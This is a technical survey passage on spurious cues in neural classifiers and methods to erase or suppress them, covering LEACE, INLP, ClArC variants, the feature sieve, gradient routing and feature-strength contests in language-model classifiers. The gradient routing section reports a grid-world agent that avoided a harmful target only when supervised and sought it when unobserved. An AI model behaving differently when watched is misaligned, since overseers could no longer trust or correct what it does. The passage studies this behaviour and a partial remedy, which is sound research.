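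The size of the damage can be calculated from the LEACE formula. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let q be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The two birds are equally common, and y and q agree in 95 percent of the examples. Suppose the network separates bird from background perfectly, so that the first entry of the representation is y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second entry is q. A last layer that uses only the first entry is right about 98 percent of the time in every group.

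LEACE sets the second entry to zero and subtracts 0.9q from the first, because 0.9 is the covariance between bird and background. For a waterbird on water, the signal in the first entry falls from 1 to 0.1, which is small compared with the noise, and accuracy on such images falls to about 58 percent. For a waterbird on land, the signal rises to 1.9, and accuracy is almost 100 percent. The last layer's output did not depend on the background before, but now water counts as evidence against a waterbird.

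The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to fit LEACE on a balanced set where bird and background are uncorrelated. LEACE then sets the second entry to zero and leaves the first unchanged. A probe can still guess the background on the original data, because the background matches the bird 95 percent of the time. That is harmless if the aim is a classifier that doesn't rely on the background. But if the data contain no conflicting examples, the cue and the label always coincide, so erasing the cue with LEACE removes everything a linear last layer could use for the task.

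Kumar and colleagues proved a related result, that INLP can damage the task information in a frozen representation even when the task and the cue occupy separate entries and the cue's entries are enough to classify the cue perfectly. The probe in their proof maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. If the task's entries help to separate those examples, using them widens the margin, so the probe gives them some weight. Projecting out the probe's weights then mixes the task and the cue together or removes part of the task, and later rounds can't undo this. Each round normally also shrinks the representation, and after enough rounds nothing may be left.

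Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the cue, so a good method should have left them unchanged. They had trained these classifiers only on examples with a single value of the cue. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences in MultiNLI, with negation words as the cue. Its accuracy fell to chance unless they had made the cue and label uncorrelated in the data for INLP. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the cue, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

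Stopping INLP early can be worse than not using it. In an artificial text task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the cue was sentence length. When cue and label agreed in 80 percent of the examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds, a natural point to stop. By then, changing the length alone changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. These results also weaken the evidence from amnesic probing, which used INLP to test whether a network relies on a property. Accuracy can fall after the erasure even if the network never used the property.

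Adversarial training has a similar weakness. If the cue and label agree in 90 percent of the examples, an adversary can guess the cue with 90 percent accuracy from a representation that holds only the intended feature, so that accuracy does not show whether the cue itself remains. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those for INLP, a representation that keeps part of the cue can give the adversary the same accuracy as one without the cue, while giving the main classifier a larger margin. In their tests, adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation in MultiNLI, and it did not significantly reduce reliance on the cues in the other three datasets. When they applied it to a classifier that did not use negation, the classifier started to use negation.

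To measure reliance, they compared each classifier with a clean one on the conflicting examples. Their *spuriousness score* is

|1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|,

with both accuracies measured on the conflicting examples. A classifier with 60 percent accuracy scores 0.25 if the clean one has 80 percent. Dividing by the clean classifier's accuracy corrects for how hard the conflicting examples are. The score needs a clean classifier, which is only available if there are enough training examples with a single value of the cue. Kumar and colleagues also recommend that anyone proposing a removal method first apply it to a clean classifier and check that it stays clean. I think this is a good test for developers too, because it would have caught most of the failures described here.

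Some newer methods try to erase the cue without harming performance on the task. SPLINCE (Holstege et al., 2025) removes the representation's covariance with the cue while keeping its covariance with the label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compared SPLINCE with other methods on frozen representations from pretrained networks, compressed to 128 numbers per example. It also tested a new preparatory step, which learns a transformation of the representation that reduces how much erasing the cue would harm a probe for the task. A standard method then erases the cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the task.

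| Erasure method | Waterbirds | Biographies (gender) | Tweets (race) | Online comments (Jigsaw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| INLP | 27.9% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 55.6% |
| LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| SPLINCE | 13.7% | 59.0% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Preparatory step, then LEACE | 74.5% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% |

After LEACE, linear probes could recover almost nothing about the cue. LEACE made performance on the worst group much worse on Waterbirds and the biographies, which fits the argument about correlated cues, but improved it on the tweets. SPLINCE did no better than LEACE on any of the four datasets. That would make sense if Pont and Garth fitted a new last layer after each erasure. The two methods remove the same directions and differ only in how they rearrange the rest, as in the two-dimensional example. SPLINCE might still do better where the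 last layer stays fixed or its weights are strongly penalized.

The preparatory step gave large gains on all four datasets, but the only evidence so far comes from the preprint that introduced it. Even its 74.5 percent on Waterbirds is well below the 88.2 percent that Izmailov and colleagues reached by fitting only a last layer to balanced images on a similar pretrained network. The comparison is rough because the setups differ, but a developer who has balanced data and only wants better worst-group accuracy should probably try retraining the last layer first. Erasure is more useful when the cue must be unreadable from the representation.

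### Non-linear probes

A non-linear probe can still recover the cue from a representation with equal class means. If one entry is −2 or 2 equally often for images with water and always 0 for images with land, both means are 0, but the square of the entry identifies the background without error. So LEACE gives no guarantee if later non-linear layers process the representation or an outsider trains a small neural network on it.

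*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) tackles this with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relations. HSIC transforms both variables with functions from a rich family and measures the covariance between the results. In one of the paper's illustrations, two variables have a correlation of 0.03, which rises to 0.88 after suitable transformations. With a rich enough family, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and then no probe can do better than guessing. Measures like this can also serve as penalties during training, for example on medical images.

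Obliviator trains a small network to turn the representation into a new one that has a low HSIC with the cue and a high HSIC with the label and the original representation. These aims conflict, and training on all of them at once gave poor, unstable results, so the method works in rounds. In each round, it first trains a network to reduce the dependence on the cue a little. It then searches for functions of the network's output that covary strongly with the label and the earlier representations but not with the cue, and keeps those for the next round.

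Akbari and colleagues plot task accuracy at each level of erasure. On the biographies, the earlier methods they tested did not fully erase gender, and some non-linear methods did worse than a linear one. Their own method, Obliviator, erased more, but accuracy on professions fell as erasure increased. It fell further when the method could not use the profession labels. Pont and Garth found that Obliviator did not help the worst group either. Worst-group accuracy was 18.7 percent on Waterbirds and 58.2 percent on the biographies, about as low as after linear erasure.

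The *LEACE* paper conjectures that no practical method can protect a representation against every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. It argues that erasing a cue is probably at least as hard as finding it, and that in the worst case the representation could hold the cue in encrypted form. Real networks are unlikely to encrypt backgrounds, so some methods may still work well in practice. In 2026, one company had language-model agents invent erasure algorithms and reported that these protected against non-linear probes better than LEACE did, with edits just as small. This is the company's own claim about agents trained on its data, and LEACE is a weak baseline because it was never designed to stop non-linear probes.

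### Erasing class information from the training images

Erasure can also act on the training data, before the network has a representation to edit. Quirke and Belrose did this with small photographs and pictures of house numbers to test how much networks depend on the simple statistics they tend to learn early. With LEACE, they treated the pixel values of an image as the vector x and erased the information about its class, so that every class had the same average image. A second method, QLEACE, also made the covariances between pixels the same in every class, so no probe that uses only the pixel values and their pairwise products can beat a constant guess.

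They measured the difficulty of learning by the area under a curve that shows validation loss for training sets of increasing size. A lower number means that the network learns the task from fewer examples. These are their results on CIFAR-10 after standardising the pixel values:

| Network | Unedited images | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
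| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (transformer for images) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

LEACE made learning harder in every architecture, although for ConvNeXt the difference in this table is no larger than the variation between runs. QLEACE made it harder still for the two simpler networks. The two modern ones also learned slowly from the QLEACE images at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*. Swin's slow phase lasted long enough that its overall measure was still higher than for unedited images. Backfiring also occurred on another dataset, CIFARNet, in fully connected networks with two or three layers, so it doesn't require a sophisticated architecture.

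QLEACE can backfire because it edits each class differently. To give all classes the same covariance, it has to stretch some and compress others. Suppose a pixel has values from 0 to 1 and a mean of 0.5 in both of two classes, but a standard deviation of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. QLEACE brings both standard deviations to 0.2 by doubling distances from the mean in the first class and multiplying them by two thirds in the second. A black pixel, originally 0 in both classes, becomes −0.5 in the first and 0.17 in the second. The means and variances now match, but the new value of a black pixel reveals the class. With thousands of pixels, the edit turns the box of possible images into a differently shaped box for each class, and a network that learns to recognise these shapes can infer the label.

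LEACE can't add information in this way, because it applies the same formula to every image regardless of class. Quirke and Belrose also tried an approximate version of QLEACE that does the same. It did not backfire, but it left some of the quadratic information, and in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. A third version adjusted the images directly by gradient descent until the means and covariances nearly matched. It slowed learning in every architecture without backfiring, but it produces no formula that can edit new images.

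All these experiments erased information about the target class itself, such as "ship" or "frog", rather than a separate cue, so they don't show that a classifier trained on images with the background erased would learn to use the bird. Erasing the background with QLEACE would also add a risk, because the edit would mark each image according to its background, which predicts the label. After deployment, the system couldn't make the same edit to a new image unless someone first told it which background the image had.

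## Penalising or blocking the cue during training

Concept erasure changes what the later layers receive. A developer can also leave the cue in place and train the network so that using the cue raises the loss, or so that the network learns the cue in a part the developer can later delete. Most of these methods require some knowledge of the cue, such as which pixels it covers, which direction represents it or which examples contain it. This knowledge doesn't come from the labels, so some of the methods can work even if the cue and the label agree in every training example.

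### Penalising gradients at marked pixels

An *input gradient* measures how fast a network's output changes when one pixel changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise this gradient at pixels that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. The loss is

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here pₙₖ is the network's predicted probability that example n belongs to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. A_nd is 1 if pixel d of example n is marked and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary loss and the last is weight decay.

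In the two-input model from the section on training dynamics, the score was s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If we mark x₂ as the cue, the middle term for one example is λ₁(1 − 2p)²w₂², where p is the probability of the positive class. This penalty is zero at the start of training, when p is 0.5, and approaches λ₁w₂² as the model becomes confident. A strong penalty therefore pushes w₂ towards zero, even without conflicting examples. Once w₂ is zero, the penalty vanishes and w₁ can grow as usual. But the penalty is also zero if p stays at 0.5, in which case the model predicts nothing.

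Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. With ordinary training, a small network reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training data and 55 percent on the test data. When they marked the squares and penalised the network for relying on them, its test accuracy matched that of the same network on digits without squares, about 96 percent. They also joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 percent after ordinary training, but made almost no difference after training with the penalty.

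Only some of the training examples need a mask. On tiny artificial images with two equally valid rules, networks always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners in about 5 percent of the images made the networks learn the other rule. Marking 50 images (0.2 percent) was enough when every training batch included some of them.

The strength λ₁ is harder to choose, because a validation set with the same cue can't show the benefit of penalising it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are of similar size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger λ₁ reduced the network to guessing.

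Instead of penalising gradients, a developer can blank out the marked pixels. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because annotations can be imprecise, but they don't compare the two methods, and blanking out the squares would presumably work as well on Decoy MNIST. Blanking also avoids a weakness of gradients, which describe only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network adds 3 to a score if the grey square is lighter than some threshold and subtracts 3 if it is darker. Away from the threshold the gradient is zero, so there is no penalty, but changing the square's shade from one side of the threshold to the other still changes the score by 6. After training with the penalty, the developer should therefore still edit the cue and measure the effect.

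If nobody knows which inputs to mark, the method can produce a series of alternative networks. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second network with those inputs penalised, and repeats. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already recovered normal accuracy, but the last networks began to use the squares again. Someone still has to inspect the networks and choose one, as with the heads in DivDis.

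### Penalising a direction in the representation

A mask records where a cue is. That is no use for a cue such as the brightness of an X-ray, because the mask would cover the whole image and penalise the bones along with the exposure. RR-ClArC, which Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Hope to Safety*, penalises a direction in the representation instead. It takes the activations a of a chosen layer and a concept vector v for the cue, and adds this term to the loss:

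( ∇ₐ[m · g(a)] · v )²

The function g stands for the layers after the chosen one, which turn a into class scores, and the vector m selects which scores to include. The term is large if a small step along v changes those scores.

To find v, the developer only needs to label each image as having the cue or not. If bright and dark X-rays produce different activations on average, that difference gives a direction for brightness, even though no particular pixel contains it. One experiment used hand X-rays in which extra brightness went with one class. A penalty on pixels did not improve the accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on brightened images (49.8 percent), whereas RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7 percent. RR-ClArC also added only about 20 percent to the training time, compared with 73 percent for the pixel penalty.

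The result depends on choosing v well. In the example from the auditing section, the cue moved the representation along (1, 0), but the best linear probe had weights (1, −1). The class score was h₁ + h₂, so its gradient is (1, 1). The penalty is therefore 1 with v = (1, 0) but 0 with v = (1, −1), so training with the probe's vector would not reduce the model's reliance on the cue. To check how much this matters in practice, Dreyer and colleagues added a cue to images and recorded how the activations moved. For VGG-16, vectors based on the covariance with the cue had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average movement, while vectors from probes had a similarity below 0.6. The covariance vectors also led to the best corrections.

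The choice of m matters because effects on different classes can cancel. If a step along v raises one class score by 2 and lowers another by 2, setting every entry of m to 1 gives no penalty because the sum of the scores doesn't change. Dreyer and colleagues instead draw each entry at random as +1 or −1 for every example. The penalty is then 0 half the time and 16 the other half, which averages to 8, the sum of the two squared effects.

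A developer can also set m to penalise a single class. In one experiment, ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish, were stamped with the time, and the network learned to use the timestamp for that class. But the same digits are legitimate evidence for a digital clock. Methods that suppressed the timestamp for all classes lowered accuracy on clocks, scoreboards and similar objects, while penalising only the score for "tench" did not.

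RR-ClArC freezes the chosen layer and all earlier ones, since v would otherwise stop pointing at the cue. The cue can therefore still be decoded from that layer, as it can after last-layer retraining. If the cue and the label always coincide, v mixes the cue with the intended feature, and the penalty discourages both. The remedy is to make pairs of the same image with and without the cue. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) did this, and the cosine similarity between the vector and the true effect of the cue rose from 0.56 to 0.82 on synthetic birds and from 0.47 to 0.62 on photographs of skin lesions.

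### What suppression does to clean inputs

Two related methods use the same concept vector without penalising gradients. A-ClArC adds the cue to the activations of every example during fine-tuning, so that the cue stops being informative. P-ClArC needs no training at all. Whenever the network runs, it replaces the activations a with

a − v ( v · (a − z) ),

where v has length 1 and z is the mean activation of examples without the cue. Every input then has the same component along v, namely the average for inputs without the cue.

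This is harmless only if inputs without the cue don't vary along v, and they often do. In the skin photographs, one cue was a bright reflection from the lamp. Bareeva and colleagues found that clean images with pale skin or white patches also had large components along the reflection's vector. These could be signs the classifier needs for its diagnosis, and P-ClArC removes them too.

Bareeva and colleagues therefore propose *conditional suppression*. The network first classifies the input normally. The correction applies only if the predicted class is associated with the cue, a detector finds the cue in the input, or both. The table shows accuracy on skin photographs without known cues and on a second test set where every image has an added reflection.

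| Network | Test images | No correction | Always suppress | Suppress for linked classes | Suppress only if both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Added reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16 | Clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG-16 | Added reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
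| EfficientNet-B0 | Added reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 63.0% |

Suppressing the cues in every image lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. For two of the three networks, it also lowered accuracy on the images with reflections, which it was supposed to improve. Suppressing cues only when the conditions were met avoided most of these losses. The strictest version did so partly by suppressing cues less often, since it barely changed ResNet-18's accuracy on images with reflections.

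Whether it is worth making suppression conditional depends on how common the cue is in deployment. For VGG-16, constant suppression works better than suppression conditioned on the predicted class for images with reflections, but worse for clean ones. Based on the figures in the table, constant suppression is better overall only if more than about 61 percent of the images have reflections.

Applying a suppression only under certain conditions doesn't help if the suppression itself doesn't work. In a dataset of synthetic birds, a green box made the networks predict one class regardless of the bird. VGG-16 correctly classified 27.3 percent of the images with the box before P-ClArC and none of them afterwards. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single direction is not always enough, and that their conditions sometimes fail to trigger.

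One reason may be that a network doesn't store a cue separately from other features. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces the *neuron spurious score*, which measures how strongly a single neuron depends on unintended cues. It reports that convolutional networks and vision transformers only partly separate these cues from other features, to a degree that varies between architectures, and that existing correction methods rest on incomplete assumptions. If a neuron responds to both the bird and the background, switching it off removes some information about both.

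SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues, tries to work with units that mix fewer concepts than neurons do. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Its main example is again identifying professions from short biographies, with gender as the cue. A person looks at what activates each feature that the classifier relies on and switches off those that represent gender. These judgements replace group labels, so SHIFT can work even when gender and profession always match in the training data. It fails if the autoencoder has not separated gender from profession. If a feature responds to women described as nurses, for example, keeping it preserves the cue, but removing it discards evidence about the profession.

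### The feature sieve

The *feature sieve* needs no description of the cue. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that unintended cues tend to be simple, so that a network computes them in its early layers and then neglects more complex features. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Train the network as usual. At the same time, train a small auxiliary network to predict the label from the activations of an early layer. The auxiliary network's gradients don't reach the main network, so it has to use the features that are already there.
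2. At regular intervals, freeze the auxiliary network and adjust only the layers before it, so that it gives every class the same probability.

The loss in the second step is −(1/K) Σ log qₖ, where K is the number of classes and qₖ is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to class k. With two classes, the loss is 2.31 if the auxiliary network gives either class a probability of 0.99, and it reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both classes have a probability of 0.5. Unlike in adversarial training, the main network cannot lower this loss by swapping the values for water and land, because the auxiliary network would then give the wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the loss would still be 2.31.

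The sieve erases whatever predicts the label early in the network. If the intended feature is itself simple, the sieve will therefore erase that. Only the validation data can prevent this, because they determine the settings, such as where to attach the auxiliary network, how large to make it and how strongly to erase. Tiwari and Shenoy tested this on images with two features that both matched the label in every training example. They chose the intended feature by randomising the other one in the validation set. These are the accuracies on test images in which the cue is random:

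| Intended feature | Cue | Ordinary training | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a digit | Colour | 57.0% | 99.5% |
| Colour | Shape of a digit | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Vehicle | Digit beside it | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| Digit | Vehicle beside it | 100% | 99.8% |

The sieve did not damage the intended feature when that feature was simpler than the cue. The search for settings includes the option of no erasure, and settings that leave a simple intended feature in place will score better on a validation set with a random cue. The gain on vehicles was small, even when the validation set showed which feature was intended. The sieve nevertheless made the vehicle easier to decode from the later layers with probes, so the representation improved more than the predictions did.

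If the validation set contains the same correlation as the training set, validation accuracy can't show whether the sieve removed the cue or the intended feature. The method then depends on the cue being simpler than the intended feature. This is plausible for many backgrounds, and Murali and colleagues found that harder cues did little harm when the intended feature predicted the label perfectly. It would be a bad assumption for a blood test in which the intended feature is one simple measurement and the cue is a complicated trace that the hospital leaves in the other measurements.

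The assumption held well enough on BAR, a set of photographs of six activities in which the usual backgrounds predict the activity, such as rocks for climbing. The training set has no conflicting examples, and the test set has only unusual backgrounds. With a validation set taken from the training data, the sieve reached 65.8 percent accuracy, compared with 35.3 percent for ordinary training. But ordinary training reached 60.9 percent when it started from a network pretrained without labels, so pretraining alone can provide much of the apparent gain. The best competing method scored 64.4 percent, a difference within the sieve's variation between runs.

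When Tiwari and Shenoy instead took the validation images from the test set, the sieve reached 72.1 percent and ordinary training 51.9 percent. Ordinary training gained more than 16 points just from using validation images with unusual backgrounds. Such images are worth collecting, if possible, whatever the training method.

Predictions from an early layer can also help identify examples where a network relies on an unintended cue. Tiwari and Shenoy (2024), in *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, report that these predictions are wrong more often, and more confidently, on such examples. They trained a small network to imitate a larger one, and used the early predictions to adjust how much the small network learned from the larger one on each example. The small network's worst-group accuracy improved on all four datasets they tried, including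 Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Gradient routing

A developer can also decide in advance which part of the network will learn from which examples, and later delete a part. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing how training passes gradients backwards through the network. In ordinary training, the derivative of the loss with respect to an activation v is a sum over the activations u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α, which can differ between examples:

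D(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If the weights for an activation are 0, the parameters that produce it get no gradient through it from that example. The activation still contributes to the output, so predictions are unaffected. The developer has to specify which examples to route, where to send them and what weights to use.

In a small test with handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and reconstruct it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest, and penalised large values. They then trained a new network to reconstruct images from the second half alone. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it gave nearly the same blurred output every time. So the second half held little information about 0 to 4 that a network of that kind could use.

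The comparison with simpler methods used a small language model trained on children's stories. The researchers wanted the model to do badly on stories that mention forests or trees, about a fifth of the data, and well on the rest. They added neurons, routed selected words from the labelled forest stories to them, and deleted these neurons after training. They compared this with data filtering, which retrains the model without the labelled forest stories.

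When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the method most resistant to relearning from 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, because filtering leaves unlabelled forest stories in the training data. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to what they call *absorption*. The labelled stories create features in the extra neurons, and these features also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories. Little error then remains on the unlabelled stories to make the rest of the network learn the same features. This looks like a useful form of gradient starvation, in which the starved features are the ones the developer wants to keep out of the rest of the network. The explanation also fits their finding that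 a competing method, which uses separate modules for labelled and unlabelled stories, removed the ability only when all the labels were present. In that method, the module for labelled stories takes no part in predicting the unlabelled ones, so it can't absorb the features needed to predict them.

Deleting part of a network can still do wide damage. In a larger language model of 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words connected with viruses and genetics to certain neurons and deleted those neurons after training. The loss rose by 1.69 on texts about virology and by 1.94 on general web text. The increase was larger on virology, as intended, only after they briefly trained the model further, first on general text and then on two virology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text.

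In the experiment closest to an unintended cue, an agent in a small grid should walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the training procedure only sometimes detects which of the two it reached. The agent can observe whether a square is supervised. It received a reward of −1 for supervised visits to the ghost and +1 for all other arrivals. The agent learned to use supervision as a cue, avoiding the ghost when supervised and seeking a nearby ghost otherwise.

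Gradient routing sent the updates from observed visits to a diamond module or a ghost module, and trained on the unobserved visits as usual. With only the diamond module in use, the agent mostly walked to the diamond, even without supervision. With 5 percent of squares under supervision, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30 percent. Training only on the observed episodes failed, however long it lasted. A likely cause is that these episodes are a biased sample, since they include arrivals only at supervised squares. A shortage of data does not explain the failure, because an agent trained on a similarly reduced number of episodes, but with every outcome visible, did eventually learn. Cloud and colleagues describe the setup as simplistic, and say the method is sensitive to its settings and requires the network to behave coherently after part of it is removed.

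The tests don't include a classifier with a cue such as the Waterbirds background, where the method would face a difficulty that doesn't arise with the stories or the grid. Every photograph of a waterbird on water trains the network on both the bird and the water, so routing the whole photograph to one region would send both features there. The developer would need examples that contain only the cue, such as empty lakes and forests, and would have to hope that the region those examples are routed to also absorbs the background features in the bird photographs.

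## Language-model classifiers: probes, fine-tuning and instructions

Developers can turn a language model into a classifier by prompting it for an answer, fine-tuning it on labelled texts, or training a probe on its activations without changing the model. With any of these methods, they can also tell the model in words which property of a text to use. How much this instruction helps depends on the method and on whether the model receives it during training or only when it is used.

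### Which of two features a classifier learns

A 2026 study trained classifiers on data in which two features were perfectly correlated, then tested them on the combinations missing from training. In one example, the task is to tell code from prose, but in the training data all the code comes with Spanish text and all the prose is in English.

| Passage | Used for | Answer from the language | Answer from code or prose |
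|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | Training | X | X |
| English prose | Training | Y | Y |
| Spanish prose | Testing | X | Y |
| English code | Testing | Y | X |

A fine-tuned language model classified the text by its language. The researchers ran the same contest between pairs of features drawn from a set of 37, which ranged from capital letters and emotional tone to lying and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim). For 663 pairs, they could produce passages with all four combinations of the features. They trained on both pairings of each, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, for 1,326 contests in total. Language models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the intended features.

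The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each contest, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y. They also trained a linear probe on the original model's activations, averaged over every word in the passage.

They measured the result in log-odds. If a classifier gives an answer the probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), in units called nats, so 5 nats means odds of about 148 to 1. The margin of feature A over feature B is the average, over the two test combinations, of the log-odds of the answer that A implies. The researchers then looked for one number per feature, its *strength* s, such that

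margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B).

The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the classifier will follow, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts who will win. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, a classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose should favor language over code by about 5 nats.

To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4 percent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 percent with probes. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4 percent of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7 percent with probes.

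The language of a passage and leetspeak, a spelling that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Both affect nearly every word. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to oneself as an AI were among the weakest. In one test of emotional tone against lying, the researchers wrote passages in which every sentence was an outrageous falsehood, such as the claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier still classified these passages by their flat tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats.

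Since both features predict the training labels perfectly, a feature's strength must come from something other than how predictive it is, much like the availability that Hermann and colleagues studied in image networks. Strength seems to depend only partly on the model. On a sample of 100 pairs, the ranking from probes on Qwen3-1.7B had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.92.

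### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For probes, a short calculation explains why a single number per feature is enough. Suppose that each feature shifts the average activation of a passage by a fixed vector. Let the passage mean be m + a or m − a depending on the first feature, and add or subtract b for the second. The four combinations then have these means:

- m + a + b and m − a − b for the two training classes
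- m + a − b and m − a + b for the two test combinations

A strongly regularised linear probe points roughly along the difference between the class means, which is 2(a + b), and its boundary passes through m. We can drop the factor of 2. The score of the first test combination is therefore

(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² + a · b − b · a − |b|² = |a|² − |b|².

The two middle terms cancel, so the result holds even if the features move the activations in overlapping directions. For example, if a = (3, 0) and b = (1, 2), the score is 2 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 4, which equals 9 − 5. The other test combination gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe follows the first feature there too. The strength of a feature is thus the squared length of the shift it causes, up to a constant factor. The two-input model from the section on training dynamics has the same property. Its cue was three times as large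 as the intended feature, and with perfect correlation the cue's contribution stayed nine times as large.

The calculation also predicts that reversing the pairing makes no difference. A probe trained on m + a − b against m − a + b points along a − b, and its score for m + a + b is again |a|² − |b|². This agrees with the experiments, where reversing the pairing changed the winner almost only for fine-tuned models. One fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The result for sycophancy against hedging flipped in the same way. The researchers could not find out what caused these flips.

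The derivation is exact for a classifier that picks the nearest class mean and approximate for the probes in the study. Real features also don't add up perfectly. But the measured activation differences matched the strengths from probes well, even for artificial features such as a random string of characters.

Feature strengths measured from average activations matched the strengths from fine-tuning much less well. Features such as a fixed opening sentence or a single emoji were far stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average activation would suggest. This may be because one emoji hardly changes an average over a whole passage, while fine-tuning can teach the model to attend to that one position. The activation difference at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the strengths from fine-tuning, compared with 0.63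 for the difference averaged over the passage. A developer therefore can't use an averaged probe to find out which cue a fine-tuned model will learn.

### What changes the winner

The simplest remedy is to name the intended feature in the prompt and instruct the model to ignore everything else. In most of the 1,326 contests, fine-tuned models relied more on the named feature with this prompt than with a neutral prompt of the same form. Naming the feature also usually helped when it had been losing, which is the case developers care about. Models relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them, perhaps because those features had little left to gain.

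The averaged probe's direction barely changed, because a and b stayed almost the same, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected the activations for every word after it. The instruction changed the model's answer but hardly changed how the model represented the passage.

Intensifying the losing feature had a similar pattern of effects. The researchers could do this for 33 of the features, for instance by making every sentence of a passage a blatant lie. It shifted fine-tuned models towards the intensified feature by an average of 3.7 nats over the pairs tested, and probes by 0.22 nats. It changed the winner in 58 percent of the near-ties with fine-tuning, but in only one of the 663 contests with probes.

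Counterexamples worked for both kinds of classifier. These are training passages from the missing combinations, labelled according to the weaker feature. Their effect depended on their number, not their share of the training data, so 50 counterexamples should help about as much in a set of 5,000 passages as in a set of 500. A developer with a large biased dataset may therefore not have to discard most of it.

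Adding all the passages from one missing combination to the training data, while still leaving out the other, moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the weaker feature. In 69 percent of cases, the classifier was then right about the combination still left out. It tended to fail when the cue was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature, and most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying. Adding the passages had almost no effect when the cue was leetspeak.

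A classifier trained on three of the four combinations can still learn a wrong rule, which may account for some of the failures. If code is the intended feature and English code is added to the training data, the rule "X for anything that is Spanish or code" fits all three combinations but gives the wrong answer for Spanish prose. Adding even a few examples of Spanish prose would rule it out.

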